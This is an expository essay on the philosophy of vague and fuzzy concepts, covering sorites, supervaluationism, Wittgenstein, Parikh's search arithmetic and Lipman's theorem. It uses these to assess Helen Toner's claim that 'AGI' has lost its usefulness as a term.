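# When Fuzzy Concepts Still Communicate, and Why the Fuzziness of "AGI" Once Mattered Less

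## What makes a concept fuzzy, and what it means for one to be useful

A fuzzy concept is one that people share without agreeing on an exact definition. Judges, parents and campaigners, for example, talk about justice every day when discussing prison sentences, quarrels over toys or tax systems, but nobody has produced a definition that all of them would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on justice begins by looking for elements that are present whenever people invoke justice, rather than with a definition. It then examines the forms justice takes in law, personal conduct and social institutions.

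"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no agreed definition either. The phrase roughly refers to an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's and at least as good. In the early 2000s, people used it to distinguish such systems from narrow AI systems, which each do one job, such as recognising postcodes, detecting credit card fraud or filtering spam.

In 2026 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in her newsletter that AGI is no longer a useful term. She accepts that people manage well enough with other fuzzy concepts, such as love, life, justice and freedom. She thinks AGI was also fine while every real system was far from anything the term could mean. Today's best systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so listeners now imagine very different things when they hear it.

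Whether she is right depends partly on which of several kinds of fuzziness "AGI" has, and on what makes a word useful.

### Borderline cases and the heap

A word is a sound or a string of letters, and a concept is the idea it expresses. "Snow" and "neige" are two words for one concept. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. For "prime number" that set is 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and every whole number is either in it or out of it.

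Most everyday words are vague, meaning they have borderline cases. In a borderline case, a competent speaker can neither clearly apply the word nor clearly withhold it, and no further fact about the thing would settle the matter. *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics* (Burnett and Sutton, 2020) uses the height of American men as an example. Anyone over six feet is clearly tall, and anyone under five feet nine is clearly not. John is in between, and learning that he is exactly five feet eleven doesn't settle whether he is tall. The paper also cites experiments in which many participants accepted sentences such as "Mary is both tall and not tall" for people in the middle range. People don't normally respond that way when they just lack information.

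Philosophers usually add two more marks of vagueness. In *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, Lanius (2021) follows Rosanna Keefe in saying that vague words have borderline cases, seem to lack sharp boundaries, and give rise to the sorites paradox. He adds that these three marks are not an agreed definition, and that some writers treat them only as symptoms. The missing boundary is easy to notice with a word like "tall". If a tall man became shorter one millimetre at a time, there would be no millimetre at which he plainly stopped being tall.

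The paradox comes from taking that observation as a rule and applying it over and over:

1. A man of 200 cm is tall.
2. If a man is tall, then a man one millimetre shorter is tall too.
3. So, after 500 applications of step 2, a man of 150 cm is tall.

Both premises seem plausible and the logic is simple, but the conclusion is false. The same reasoning, starting from a short man and working upwards, leads to the conclusion that nobody is tall. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap", because the ancient version started from the premises that one grain of wheat is not a heap and that adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC.

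Philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry (1997, revised 2025), most think it does go wrong somewhere, in part because people use words like "heap" successfully all the time without ending up in absurdities. Everyone in the debate accepts that people can communicate with words like "tall", so a theory of vagueness has to explain, among other things, how they do it.

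### Other ways of being inexact

In casual speech "vague" can mean almost any failure to be specific. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, invented three number words to separate the main kinds:

- Every number above 15 is *nice1*, and every number below 13 is not. The rule stops there, which leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided, and no amount of arithmetic will decide them. *Nice1* is vague.
- *Nice2* has two separate rules. By one it applies to exactly the numbers above 15, by the other to exactly the numbers above 14. Someone who calls 15 *nice2* only has to say which rule they have in mind. *Nice2* is ambiguous.
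- *Nice3* applies to every number above 15 and to no others. It covers infinitely many numbers and leaves none of them undecided. *Nice3* is general, and perfectly exact.

Ordinary words are often ambiguous, general, and vague at once. Roy Sorensen's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry is "child". It is ambiguous because it can mean a young person or somebody's offspring of any age. It is general because it covers both girls and boys. In the sense of "young person", it is also vague because there is no day on which childhood clearly ends.

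The practical difference is in how a speaker can clarify the word. If a listener takes "child" the wrong way, the speaker can say "I meant offspring" without departing from ordinary English. But a speaker can't make "child" mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. A legislature may adopt that definition for a purpose, but as Sorensen points out, it is then departing from the word's ordinary meaning. It makes sense to ask whether the new line is simple and fruitful and how much established usage it preserves, but not whether it is true that childhood ends at eighteen.

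Context dependence is also different from vagueness. Someone who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player, so a listener needs to know which group the speaker has in mind. Even when the speaker names the group, "tall" is still vague, because some jockeys are borderline tall for a jockey.

Philosophers disagree about whether having borderline cases is what makes a concept vague. Sainsbury (1990), in *Concepts without boundaries*, argued that even words that are not vague can have borderline cases, and that a truly vague concept draws no boundaries at all. Fine's *nice1* is undecided from exactly 13 to exactly 15, so its borderline zone has a sharp edge at each end, whereas the zone of borderline tall men has no such edges. By Sainsbury's standard, *nice1* looks incomplete rather than vague. This distinction matters little for communication, because a listener who has to classify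 the number 14 can't do so in either case. The common definition of vagueness is still the one based on borderline cases.

The number of scales a word involves matters more for AGI. "Tall" has one scale, height, and is unclear only about how much height is enough. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts such words with multidimensional ones such as "intelligent". With "intelligent", it is also unclear which qualities matter and how to weigh them. Two people can agree about every ability of a chess prodigy who cannot hold a conversation and still disagree about how intelligent she is. We can't rank people by intelligence on a single scale, as we can by height. "Artificial general intelligence" presumably inherits these problems from "intelligence", and "general" adds the question of how many kinds of task are enough.

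"Fuzzy" is best used as an umbrella term for any concept without one exact, shared meaning, whatever the reason. It covers vagueness, ambiguity, ongoing disputes over what a concept properly includes, and what philosophers call open texture, the possibility that it will be unclear whether even a normally clear word applies to an unforeseen case. It does not cover generality, since a general word such as *nice3* can still be completely exact.

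### Sharpenings

If "tall" has no exact boundary, it is not obvious how a sentence containing it can be true. One influential answer starts with the ways the word could be sharpened. A sharpening of a vague word (philosophers say "precisification") is an exact definition that fits all the word's clear cases. For adult men, "at least 180 cm" is a sharpening of "tall", but "at least 120 cm" is not, because it would count clearly short men as tall.

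The theory that Fine defended, supervaluationism, evaluates a sentence on every sharpening at once. The sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise undecided. With just three sharpenings, which is of course far too few, the rule works like this:

| Sentence | "Tall" means at least 178 cm | At least 181 cm | At least 184 cm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
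| A man of 195 cm is tall | true | true | true | true |
| A man of 165 cm is tall | false | false | false | false |
| A man of 182 cm is tall | true | true | false | undecided |
| A man of 182 cm is tall or not tall | true | true | true | true |

The last row shows the advantage of sharpenings over a simpler theory, which would add a third value, "undecided", to "true" and "false" and work out the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. Fine's counterexample is a coloured blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all undecided. "The blob is pink and small" is undecided too, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. Both compounds join two undecided parts with "and", so the values of the parts cannot explain the difference. Sharpenings explain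 it because the blob is both pink and small on some sharpenings but not others, and is both pink and red on none.

The rule also explains what goes wrong in the sorites. Every sharpening of "tall" has a cut-off at some millimetre, so step 2 fails on every sharpening and is therefore false. But the cut-off differs between sharpenings, which is why nobody can point to the millimetre where the reasoning breaks down.

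A supervaluationist has to accept that "there is a height at which tallness begins" is true, even though there is no particular height at which it is true that tallness begins. For example, "tallness begins at 181 cm" is true on one sharpening and false on the others, so it is undecided. Critics find this hard to accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the sorites. Another difficulty is that the set of acceptable sharpenings is itself fuzzy. A cut-off of 180 cm for "tall" is reasonable and one of 120 cm is not, but 173 cm is hard to judge. Epistemicists, including Timothy Williamson, reject supervaluationism and hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary whose location nobody can know.

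We can still use the supervaluationist rule to describe how people reason with loose words without settling that argument. It separates the sentences everybody can agree on, however they would sharpen the word, from those on which they will disagree. Toner pictures AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points rather than a single point. A natural way to make that picture exact is to treat the cloud as a set of sharpenings, with each definition as a point.

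The fit is not perfect, because sharpenings of one word have to agree about its clear cases, and the definitions of AGI in circulation may not. Égré notes that the exact readings of a vague word lie close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the meanings of an ambiguous word are usually far apart, like the two meanings of "bat". If the definitions of AGI turned out to be far apart, the term would be more like "bat" than "tall".

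### Working despite fuzziness, and working because of it

A word is useful if it helps speaker and listener achieve the purpose of their conversation. This is narrower than the ordinary notion Lanius starts from, that a thing is useful if it helps somebody get something they want. By the ordinary notion, a word that helps a speaker mislead an audience is useful to the speaker, but misleading them does not count as successful communication.

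How exact a concept needs to be also depends on its purpose. "Look for the tall man by the ticket office" is enough to find someone at a half-empty station, but not at one full of basketball players, even though "tall" is equally vague in both cases. Toner sets a modest standard of this kind: a fuzzy concept is fine as long as invoking it lets the speaker gesture in a direction that the listener understands.

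Lanius argues that a vague word can be useful without its vagueness contributing anything. He compares it to a pen holding up someone's hair. Every pen has some colour, but the colour doesn't keep the hair in place. His main example comes from the logician Rohit Parikh. Ann asks Bob to fetch a book from the library and tells him only that it is blue. They differ slightly on which shades count as blue, but Bob still finds the book faster by starting with the books he considers blue than by searching at random. The word helps despite its vagueness, because it would have helped at least as much if Ann and Bob had agreed on exactly which shades were blue.

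Saying that a word works *because of* its vagueness is a much stronger claim than saying it works despite it, since it implies that an exact word would have worked less well. Many arguments for the stronger claim are actually about generality. Calling a sweater red saves the trouble of checking whether it is scarlet, but that is because "red" covers many shades. A word that covered the same shades with an exact boundary would save the same trouble. Green and van Deemter reached a similar view in *The utility of vagueness*. After the fourth in a series of experiments, they argued that the benefits of vague terms come from other things that accompany vagueness, not from vagueness itself.

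Toner makes both kinds of claim, though most of her argument depends only on the weaker one. She makes the weaker claim when she writes that fuzziness "doesn't have to be a big problem", meaning that people can communicate despite it, and when she says that the differences between definitions of AGI were always there but once did little harm. She makes the stronger claim about "AGI-pilled", a slang term for someone who expects AI to become very powerful very soon, when she says that its vagueness is more of a feature than a bug. Evidence that people with different definitions of AGI once understood each other would support only the weaker claim.

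## How people understand each other without sharp boundaries

Toner considers a word good enough if it lets a speaker gesture in a direction the listener understands. This standard resembles an example Ludwig Wittgenstein used against the much stricter view of meaning held by Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic. Frege held that a concept must settle, for every object, whether the object falls under it. "Positive square root of 4" meets this requirement because only 2 falls under it, but "house" does not. Richard Vulich, discussing Frege's requirement, points out that defining a house as something with four walls and a roof would exclude igloos, while defining it as a place where people live and sleep would include prisons and hotels.

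Frege had a good reason to require sharp boundaries in mathematics, where nobody can safely deduce anything from a theorem that may be neither true nor false. But he applied the requirement to ordinary talk too. Vulich quotes him doubting whether the question "Are we still Christians?" makes sense if nothing determines who counts as a Christian. Frege also compared a concept to an area, and said that an area with vague boundaries is not an area.

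### Exact enough for the purpose

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines standing with another person in a city square and saying "Stand roughly there", with a wave of the hand. He draws no boundary, but the other person still knows where to go. The example is his reply to Frege, whom he took to mean that nobody can do anything with an area without sharp boundaries.

A chalk line around the spot would be more exact, but the line has a width, so someone could ask whether a foot on the chalk counts as inside. Using the edge of the chalk as the boundary would settle that, but then someone could ask which instruments will detect a foot that crosses it. Extra exactness stops being useful to two people in a square long before this point.

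Wittgenstein concludes that exactness is relative to a goal. Calling something inexact criticises it for achieving its goal less well than something more exact would. Nobody criticises an astronomer for failing to give the distance to the sun to the nearest foot, or a customer for failing to tell a joiner the width of a table to a thousandth of an inch. A host who says that dinner is at one o'clock exactly doesn't expect the guests to consult an observatory clock. Similarly, people could use a measurement like "ten paces from the oak" before anyone defined a pace as 75 cm, though the definition helps when paced distances must match a surveyor's tape.

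He treats explanations in the same way. An explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding someone could imagine. A perverse traveller could go the opposite way from where a signpost points, but the signpost is still in order if it normally gets people to the right place.

Too much blur can still be a problem. Wittgenstein compares replacing a loose concept with an exact one to drawing a sharp version of a blurred picture. If the picture shows a blurred red rectangle, several sharp rectangles would match it equally well, much as several exact definitions would fit the word "tall". But if the colours run together with no trace of an outline, a circle or a heart would be as faithful as a rectangle. He thought people looking for definitions in ethics and aesthetics were in this second position.

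Vulich defends Frege with an example in which two friends, Mark and Tom, disagree about whether Travis, who has a growing bald spot at the back of his head, is bald. They argue as if one of them were wrong about what baldness is, rather than agreeing that each has his own definition. Vulich takes this as evidence that people who are after the truth presuppose an ideally sharp concept. This is a fair description of how such arguments go, but Mark and Tom have chosen a borderline case, and their whole purpose is to classify it. If Mark had only wanted Tom to find Travis in a room full of men with thick hair, "the bald one" would probably have worked, even though Tom wouldn't call Travis bald himself.

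### Ann's blue book

Rohit Parikh put numbers on this kind of success with a case about Ann and Bob, who differ over which books are blue. *Vagueness and utility* (Parikh, 1994) used the case to show that vague words can be useful. In the version in *The Sorites paradox, Fuzzy Logic, and Wittgenstein's Language Games* (Parikh, 2021), Ann telephones Bob from the college where they both teach and asks him to bring in her topology book. She tells him it is blue, then goes to lunch, so he can't ask her anything else. She owns 1,000 books.

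Suppose Bob would call 250 of them blue. He looks at one book at a time, starting with those 250, and recognises the right one when he sees it. Let *p* be the probability that Ann's book is among the 250.

- With no description at all, Bob would look at about 500 books on average, half of the total.
- If the book is among his 250, he finds it after about 125.
- If it is not, he looks at all 250 for nothing and then at half of the remaining 750 on average, which makes 625.

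His average search is therefore 125*p* + 625(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 625 − 500*p*.

| Probability *p* that the book is among Bob's blue ones | Average number of books he looks at | Compared with no description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 375 fewer |
| 0.9 | 175 | 325 fewer |
| 0.5 | 375 | 125 fewer |
| 0.25 | 500 | no difference |
| 0.1 | 575 | 75 more |
| 0 | 625 | 125 more |

The description starts to help when *p* passes 0.25, because a pile of 250 books picked at random would contain the right one with that probability. Even if there is only an even chance that Bob would call Ann's book blue, he saves a quarter of the work.

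The rule holds for any collection. Suppose there are *N* items and the listener applies the word to a share *s* of them. If the item is in that group, the average search is *sN*/2. If it isn't, the listener goes through all *sN* and then half of the rest, which is (1 + *s*)*N*/2. Weighting these by *p* and 1 − *p* gives:

average search = (*N*/2)(1 + *s* − *p*)

Without the word, the average search covers *N*/2 items. The word shortens the average search by a fraction *p* − *s*, so it helps whenever the chance that the item is in the listener's group (*p*) exceeds that group's share of all items (*s*).

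In Parikh's example, Ann calls 250 books blue, Bob calls 300 blue, and both call 225 of the same books blue. If Ann's book is equally likely to be any of the ones she calls blue, then *p* is 225/250, or 0.9, and *s* is 0.3. The word "blue" cuts Bob's average search by 60 per cent, from 500 books to 200, even though he and Ann would disagree about whether 100 of the books are blue.

The formula also implies that a word can shorten a search by at most a fraction 1 − *s* and lengthen it by at most *s*. If Bob calls only 50 of the 1,000 books blue, complete agreement makes his search 95 per cent shorter, while a complete misunderstanding makes it 5 per cent longer. A word that he applies to 800 of the books can shorten the search by at most 20 per cent but lengthen it by as much as 80 per cent. People can therefore be quite careless with words for uncommon things, at least when a mistake only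 makes a search longer.

When *p* is below *s*, the word misleads Bob only because he doesn't know that he and Ann use it differently. If he knew that most of the books Ann calls blue were ones he would call green, he could start with the other pile and still expect to check fewer than 500 books.

Because Ann and Bob apply "blue" to different sets of books, Parikh concludes that Ann helped Bob without conveying any proposition to him, and that philosophers were wrong to look for a semantics and a logic of such words. These conclusions don't follow from the arithmetic, which would be the same if "blue" had an exact boundary that nobody could know, as epistemicists believe, and Ann and Bob each guessed it slightly wrong.

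Parikh also explains why people can reason with vague words without constantly running into the sorites paradox. The argument about tall men needed 500 applications of the rule that one millimetre makes no difference. That rule is inconsistent with the facts that a man of 200 cm is tall and a man of 150 cm is not. But any argument that uses fewer than 500 of the one-millimetre steps leaves out at least one, and if we imagine the boundary of "tall" at the missing step, everything the argument uses is true. So a short argument can't produce a contradiction. It can still stretch the word too far, since 400 steps would make a man of 160 cm tall, but people rarely take more than a few steps in everyday life.

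### The emperor's thief

Bob, as described so far, sorts books into blue and not blue, and searches the second pile in any order. In *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, the computer scientist Kees van Deemter argues that a listener can do better by treating "blue" as a matter of degree. Parikh had made a similar point in 1994, when he wrote that Bob would probably try the bluish books next.

In van Deemter's story, one of a Chinese emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond. The only witness says "The thief is tall!" and dies. Suppose the emperor takes "tall" to mean taller than average, which covers about 500 men. If the thief is one of them, the emperor's men search 250 people on average. But if the witness used "tall" more loosely and the thief is slightly below average height, they search all 500 tall men and then, on average, half of the others, 750 in total. With no description, they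 would have searched 500 on average. The emperor could make this less likely by counting more men as tall, but then there would be more tall men to search. He can rule it out only by counting everybody as tall, which makes the description useless.

Now suppose the emperor recognises borderline cases. He judges that 100 of the eunuchs are definitely tall, 400 are doubtful and 500 are definitely not tall, and he thinks the thief is equally likely to be in either of the first two groups. If he searches the 100 first, then the doubtful men, he needs 50 searches on average when the thief is in the first group and 300 when the thief is in the second, for an overall average of 175. The average would have been 250 if he had counted both groups as "tall" and searched them in any order, and 300 if he had counted only the 100 as tall and grouped the doubtful men with the short ones.

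As with Ann's books, a searcher should start with the group whose members are each most likely to be the right one, and here each definitely tall man is four times as likely to be the thief as each doubtful man. The extra category can also lengthen the search. If the witness's idea of "tall" is so odd that the thief is definitely short, the emperor searches 400 doubtful men before reaching the right group. Van Deemter proves that the three-way division shortens the search on average if the doubtful men don't outnumber the definitely short ones and a man whom a witness calls "tall" is more likely to be doubtful than definitely short. The second condition seems safe to assume for most witnesses.

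The emperor can do even better by searching the eunuchs in order of height, starting with the tallest. This order is best only if taller men are more likely to seem tall to a witness. Égré describes a similar early statistical account of vagueness, in which the judgement that something is a heap changes smoothly with the number of grains instead of jumping at one number.

People can rank men by height without agreeing on where "tall" begins. A witness who puts the cut-off at 175 cm and an emperor who puts it at 185 cm would line the men up in the same order. They don't need to agree on numerical degrees of tallness either, and people tend to disagree about such degrees. When Parikh asked people in Sicily to rate from 0 to 1 how true it was that a handkerchief is an item of clothing, they gave very different numbers. But a shared order is guaranteed only for words with a single scale. Two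 people who weigh memory and originality differently may rank the same candidates for "most intelligent" in different orders, and then the search can start with the wrong people.

One objection is that a listener with a yes-or-no idea of "tall" could get the same benefit by remembering that other people draw the line elsewhere. The tallest men count as tall almost wherever the line is drawn, so it makes sense to search them first. Van Deemter replies that a listener who reasons this way already understands the word as vague. Another objection is that the witness should have given an exact height, such as "185 cm". Van Deemter answers that people would hear this as "about 185 cm", and that a strict range, such as 183 to 187 cm, would cause the same kind of false start if the thief's actual height fell just outside it.

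Lanius makes the more damaging objection that the benefit comes from the ability to rank the men, not from vagueness. An invented word could rank people by height and still have an exact cut-off at 170 cm, and the emperor could use it in the same way. This seems right, and it leaves open whether exact words would do even better. But it doesn't affect van Deemter's advice to the listener, who has to work with the word the witness used.

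### When it fails

These cases suggest that to communicate successfully with a fuzzy word, the speaker's and listener's meanings must overlap enough and the purpose must tolerate some error. The case at hand should not be borderline, and it helps if the listener can ask for clarification.

For searches, "enough" overlap means that *p* exceeds *s*. Ordinary speakers can have too little overlap, as with the word "evening". Van Deemter cites research on the wording of weather forecasts, which found that some people think evening starts at dinner time and others at sunset. In a northern summer, the sun may set several hours after dinner. If a forecaster who goes by dinner time predicts rain "in the evening", a walker who goes by sunset may still think of seven o'clock as afternoon and get caught in the rain. With the same definitions, the two would understand each other well enough in October,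 when dinner and sunset are close together.

Overlap is an average over many cases, so it doesn't help anyone whose case falls at the border. Parikh retells a Hindu story about the evil king Hiranyakashipu, who asked the god Brahma for a promise that he would not die inside or outside a residence, by day or by night, or at the hands of a human being or an animal. A creature that was half man and half lion killed him at dusk, on a doorstep. Nearly every death in history fits clearly into the king's categories, so his wording was good enough for most purposes. His mistake was to rely on it against an opponent who could choose the case. Lawyers who draft tax rules have the same problem, because people who want to avoid a tax look for arrangements the wording doesn't clearly cover.

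How much error is tolerable depends on the consequences. When Bob guesses wrong, he loses time but can go on to the other pile. If he had to leave for the two o'clock class after checking only the books he considers blue, the same *p* of 0.9 would mean that Ann taught without her book one time in ten. She might accept that risk for a textbook but not for a passport. *Vagueness and linguistics*, by van Rooij, describes a related phenomenon, loose talk, in which people say things that may be strictly false but are true enough for the conversation. The same looseness can be dangerous in a different conversation. Parikh's example is the sentence "A is massing troops on the border with B". One soldier is clearly too few and a million are clearly enough, but governments and generals differ about the numbers in between. A newspaper reader doesn't need to settle the number to get the general idea.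 But if B has promised to attack as soon as A masses troops, and the two governments have different numbers in mind, A may start a war with a deployment it considered routine.

Asking again can rescue a conversation that fails on the other three counts. Wittgenstein imagines being told to show the children a game and teaching them to gamble with dice. The person who told him can say he didn't mean that sort of game, even if he hadn't thought of dice when he gave the instruction. The emperor can't get a correction like this because his witness is dead, and Bob can't get one because Ann has gone to lunch. If Bob could reach her after finishing his 300 blue books, he could ask whether the cover is closer to green or to purple, and her answer might spare him most of the remaining 700.

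Lanius objects that real speakers don't usually have private, exact meanings that they assume everybody shares. They can often tell that a book is borderline blue, say so, and agree not to rely on the word. This makes ordinary conversation more robust than Parikh's arithmetic implies, but only when someone notices the problem. Bob finds out that he and Ann differ because he runs out of blue books. If she had only mentioned over lunch that her favourite book was blue, he would have nodded, and they could have gone years without noticing that they had different books in mind.

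## Whether vagueness ever beats precision

In Parikh's library example, Bob looks at 200 books on average because he and Ann apply "blue" to slightly different sets. If he had used Ann's set of 250, he would have looked at only 125 on average. A shared, exact boundary for "blue" would have saved him time, yet English speakers haven't agreed on one despite using the word for centuries.

The economist Barton Lipman (2025) poses this as a general puzzle in *Why is Language Vague?* He wrote the first version in 1999, and the whole abstract reads "I don't know." He proves that in the standard model of communication between people with the same goals, some exact language always does at least as well as a vague one. He still thinks vague words are useful, and that the standard model leaves out whatever makes them so.

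### Lipman's theorem

The model is a game with two players. The speaker observes something, such as a person's height, and picks one word from a fixed list. The listener, who doesn't know the height, hears the word and chooses an action. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the height and the action, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. The interesting case has fewer words than heights, since otherwise the speaker could use a different word for every height.

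An exact language in this game is a rule that gives each height one word. Lipman models a vague language as a rule that picks the word at random for some heights. Suppose the only possible heights are 180, 185 and 190 cm, and the speaker always says "short" at 180 and "tall" at 190 but tosses a coin at 185. The listener then can't tell where "tall" begins, and 185 cm behaves like a borderline case.

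The proof is short:

1. Tossing a coin at 185 cm amounts to choosing at random between two exact languages. "Tall" starts at 185 cm in one of them and at 190 cm in the other.
2. However the listener responds to the words, the average payoff of the vague language is the average of what the two exact languages would earn.
3. An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it, so at least one of the exact languages does at least as well.

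The same reasoning works for any number of heights and words. The vague language never beats the best exact language in the mixture, and it ties only when all the exact ones do equally well.

In Lipman's example, a speaker has to describe Mr X to someone collecting him from an airport. Suppose two strangers are also waiting there. The listener can see who is tallest and who is shortest but can't measure anyone, and may approach only one person. Heights are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, so a man at 0.7 is taller than 70 per cent of the population. The speaker has two words available to describe Mr X.

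In the best exact language, the speaker says "tall" if Mr X's height is above the median and "short" if it is below. The listener approaches the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short". If Mr X's height is *h*, he is the tallest of the three with probability *h*², because both strangers must be shorter. Averaging over his possible heights gives a success rate of 7/12, or 0.583. The median is the best cut-off for any number of strangers and any continuous distribution of heights.

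Lipman compares this with another equilibrium, meaning a pair of rules that neither player can improve on alone. The speaker uses one word for heights between about 0.21 and 0.79 and the other for both extremes. The listener approaches the middle person on hearing the first word, and tosses a coin between the tallest and the shortest on hearing the other. They succeed with a probability of about 0.43. This is a poor illustration of vague words, because the speaker's words still mark exact ranges and only the listener acts at random. It is easy to work out the results for a "tall" that really is vague:

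| How the speaker uses the two words | Chance of finding Mr X |
|---|---|
| Says nothing, so the listener guesses | 0.333 |
| "Tall" above the median, "short" below it | 0.583 |
| The same, but tosses a coin between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.573 |
| Says "tall" with a probability equal to the height | 0.500 |
| One word for middling heights, one for both extremes | 0.43 |

A borderline zone containing a fifth of the population lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point. When the person described is near the median height, approaching the tallest person is about as likely to succeed as approaching the shortest, so it hardly matters which word the speaker uses. The theorem rules out any benefit from vagueness in this game, but it doesn't imply that vagueness does much harm.

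### Obvious objections

One objection is that nobody sees heights well enough to apply a cut-off at 181 cm. Lipman answers that an exact language could sort people's impressions instead, with a rule such as saying "tall" whenever one thinks the man is more likely than not to be over 181 cm. The theorem applies to impressions too. A critic might reply that people's impressions aren't that definite. Lipman agrees, and suspects that this is the real explanation for why language is vague. He cites the statistician Leonard Savage's point that nobody can be confident of having written the best possible ten-word telegram, even though the number of possible telegrams is finite. Perhaps people's view of the world is itself vague, rather than an exact view that they describe vaguely. Lipman knows of no mathematical model of such a view.

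Exact cut-offs could vary with context, just as vague words seem to. People can call both a newborn and a basketball player tall, and an exact cut-off could likewise be 15 inches for newborns and 6 feet 10 for professional players. Memorising every cut-off would be a burden, but memorising a vague standard for each group might be just as hard. *Vague language and context dependence*, by Lim and Wu, gets a more favourable result by widening the notion of vagueness to cover words whose meaning depends on context, so the benefit it finds comes from context dependence rather than borderline cases. Language of this kind necessarily arises in the best equilibria of many standard conversational situations, and people in Lim and Wu's laboratory experiments used it successfully.

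Another objection starts from Sainsbury's suggestion that people learn words from clear cases outwards. A newcomer to a society with an exact cut-off for "tall" might learn from how others classify people only that those under 5 feet 5 are short and those over 6 feet 6 are tall. Over the generations, the word would become vague. Lipman finds this plausible for "nice" or "red" but not for height, where the newcomer could use a dictionary and a tape measure. But the airport example suggests that knowing the cut-off would rarely make much difference, so many people wouldn't bother to look it up. That would explain why vague words persist without showing that their vagueness is useful.

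Many words combine several qualities, but that doesn't make vagueness better than precision either. A speaker who knows Mr X's height and weight might do best with "large" and "small", even though the listener couldn't infer anything definite about his height from either word. But the best rule for choosing between them would still have an exact boundary between the combinations of height and weight that count as "large" and those that count as "small".

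### "Around 40"

In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) locate vagueness in the meaning of an expression, not in a random choice of words. "Tall" means at least as tall as some threshold *t*, and the language leaves *t* open. Similarly, "around 40" means between 40 − *t* and 40 + *t*. In their view, Lipman has described only a vague use of words, which is possible even when the words themselves are precise. A speaker may call a square a rectangle one day and a rhombus another, but both words have exact definitions.

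*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector, Mortier and Verheyen, 2020) argues that vagueness can help when the speaker is unsure. It distinguishes such speakers from those who know the exact figure but leave it out because the listener doesn't need it. Suppose someone asks how many people attended a meeting. To keep the arithmetic simple, attendance comes in multiples of ten from 0 to 80, and the listener initially considers all nine numbers equally likely. The speaker's best guess is 40, but she can rule out only 0 and 80.

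| Number of people | Speaker's probability | Listener's, after "between 10 and 70" | Listener's, after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 30 and 50 (each) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 and 60 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 and 70 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 80 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The last column comes from the listener's uncertainty about *t*. If *t* is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, then an attendance of 40 fits all five values. Attendances of 30 and 50 each fit four, and so on down to 0 and 80, which each fit only one. That makes 25 combinations, five of which have an attendance of 40, so 40 gets a probability of 5/25, or 0.20. The listener's beliefs therefore peak at 40, as the speaker's do, though less sharply.

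Égré and Spector measure how far the listener's beliefs are from the speaker's with a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence. People are more surprised by an outcome the less likely they thought it was. If the speaker's probabilities are right, the divergence is the amount by which the listener's average surprise on learning the true number exceeds the speaker's. It is zero if their beliefs are identical, and infinite if the listener has ruled out a number that the speaker considers possible. As a formula, where *P* stands for the speaker's probabilities and *Q* for the listener's:

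divergence = sum over all numbers *k* of *P*(*k*) × log(*P*(*k*)/*Q*(*k*))

The divergence is 0.89 after "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 after "around 40". This means that after the exact phrase, the listener typically gives the true number a probability 2.4 times lower than the speaker does, compared with 1.9 times lower after the vague phrase.

A narrower range, such as "between 30 and 50", does infinitely badly on this measure, because the speaker gives a probability of 0.01 to each of four numbers outside it. The result depends heavily on this penalty. If a speaker willing to be wrong 4 per cent of the time said "between 30 and 50", the listener would give the true number a probability of one third in the other 96 per cent of cases, which is higher than any probability in the last column of the table.

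This result doesn't contradict Lipman's theorem. A speaker who always says "around 40" when she has these beliefs, rather than choosing her words at random, has an exact language by his definition. She could also reduce the divergence to zero by stating her probabilities: 64 per cent for 40, 16 per cent each for 30 and 50, and 1 per cent each for 10, 20, 60 and 70. Égré and Spector admit that vague words would lose their advantage if speakers could do this freely, but they note that such sentences are cumbersome.

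In his 2025 postscript, Lipman replies that their account depends on stating probabilities being harder than saying "around". If stating them took no effort, speakers could divide their possible states of belief into exact groups with a word for each, and by his theorem they would do at least as well as with "around". He agrees that this is unrealistic, and takes it as further evidence that the standard model is missing something.

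Stating probabilities takes effort in real conversations, so "around 40" has an advantage over the exact phrases available to English speakers. This supports the modest claim that at least one vague expression is sometimes more informative than any exact range. Égré and Spector conjecture that every vague word has some context where this is true. They sketch the argument for "tall" but leave open how it would work for words with many dimensions.

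### Nine other arguments

Lanius reviews nine arguments for the value of vagueness and rejects all of them. He includes the blue books and the emperor's eunuchs under the argument that vague communication succeeds. In several of the others, he finds that the benefit credited to vagueness comes from generality, as Roy Sorensen had argued with the example of the red sweater. For example, "Anna is tall" and "Anna is over 170 cm" both remain true if Anna turns out to be a centimetre shorter than people thought, though only the first is vague. Someone who hears that an earthquake killed 324,542 people may remember a year later only that it killed many, but "more than 1,000" is also easy to remember and has an exact boundary.

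Lanius argues that people could use exact words without measuring everything, contrary to a common claim. He imagines replacing "blue" with "blue*", an exact word defined by wavelength. People would still recognise most blue* things by looking, since few things are close to the boundary. A measurement would settle those few cases, whereas no measurement can settle a borderline case of "blue".

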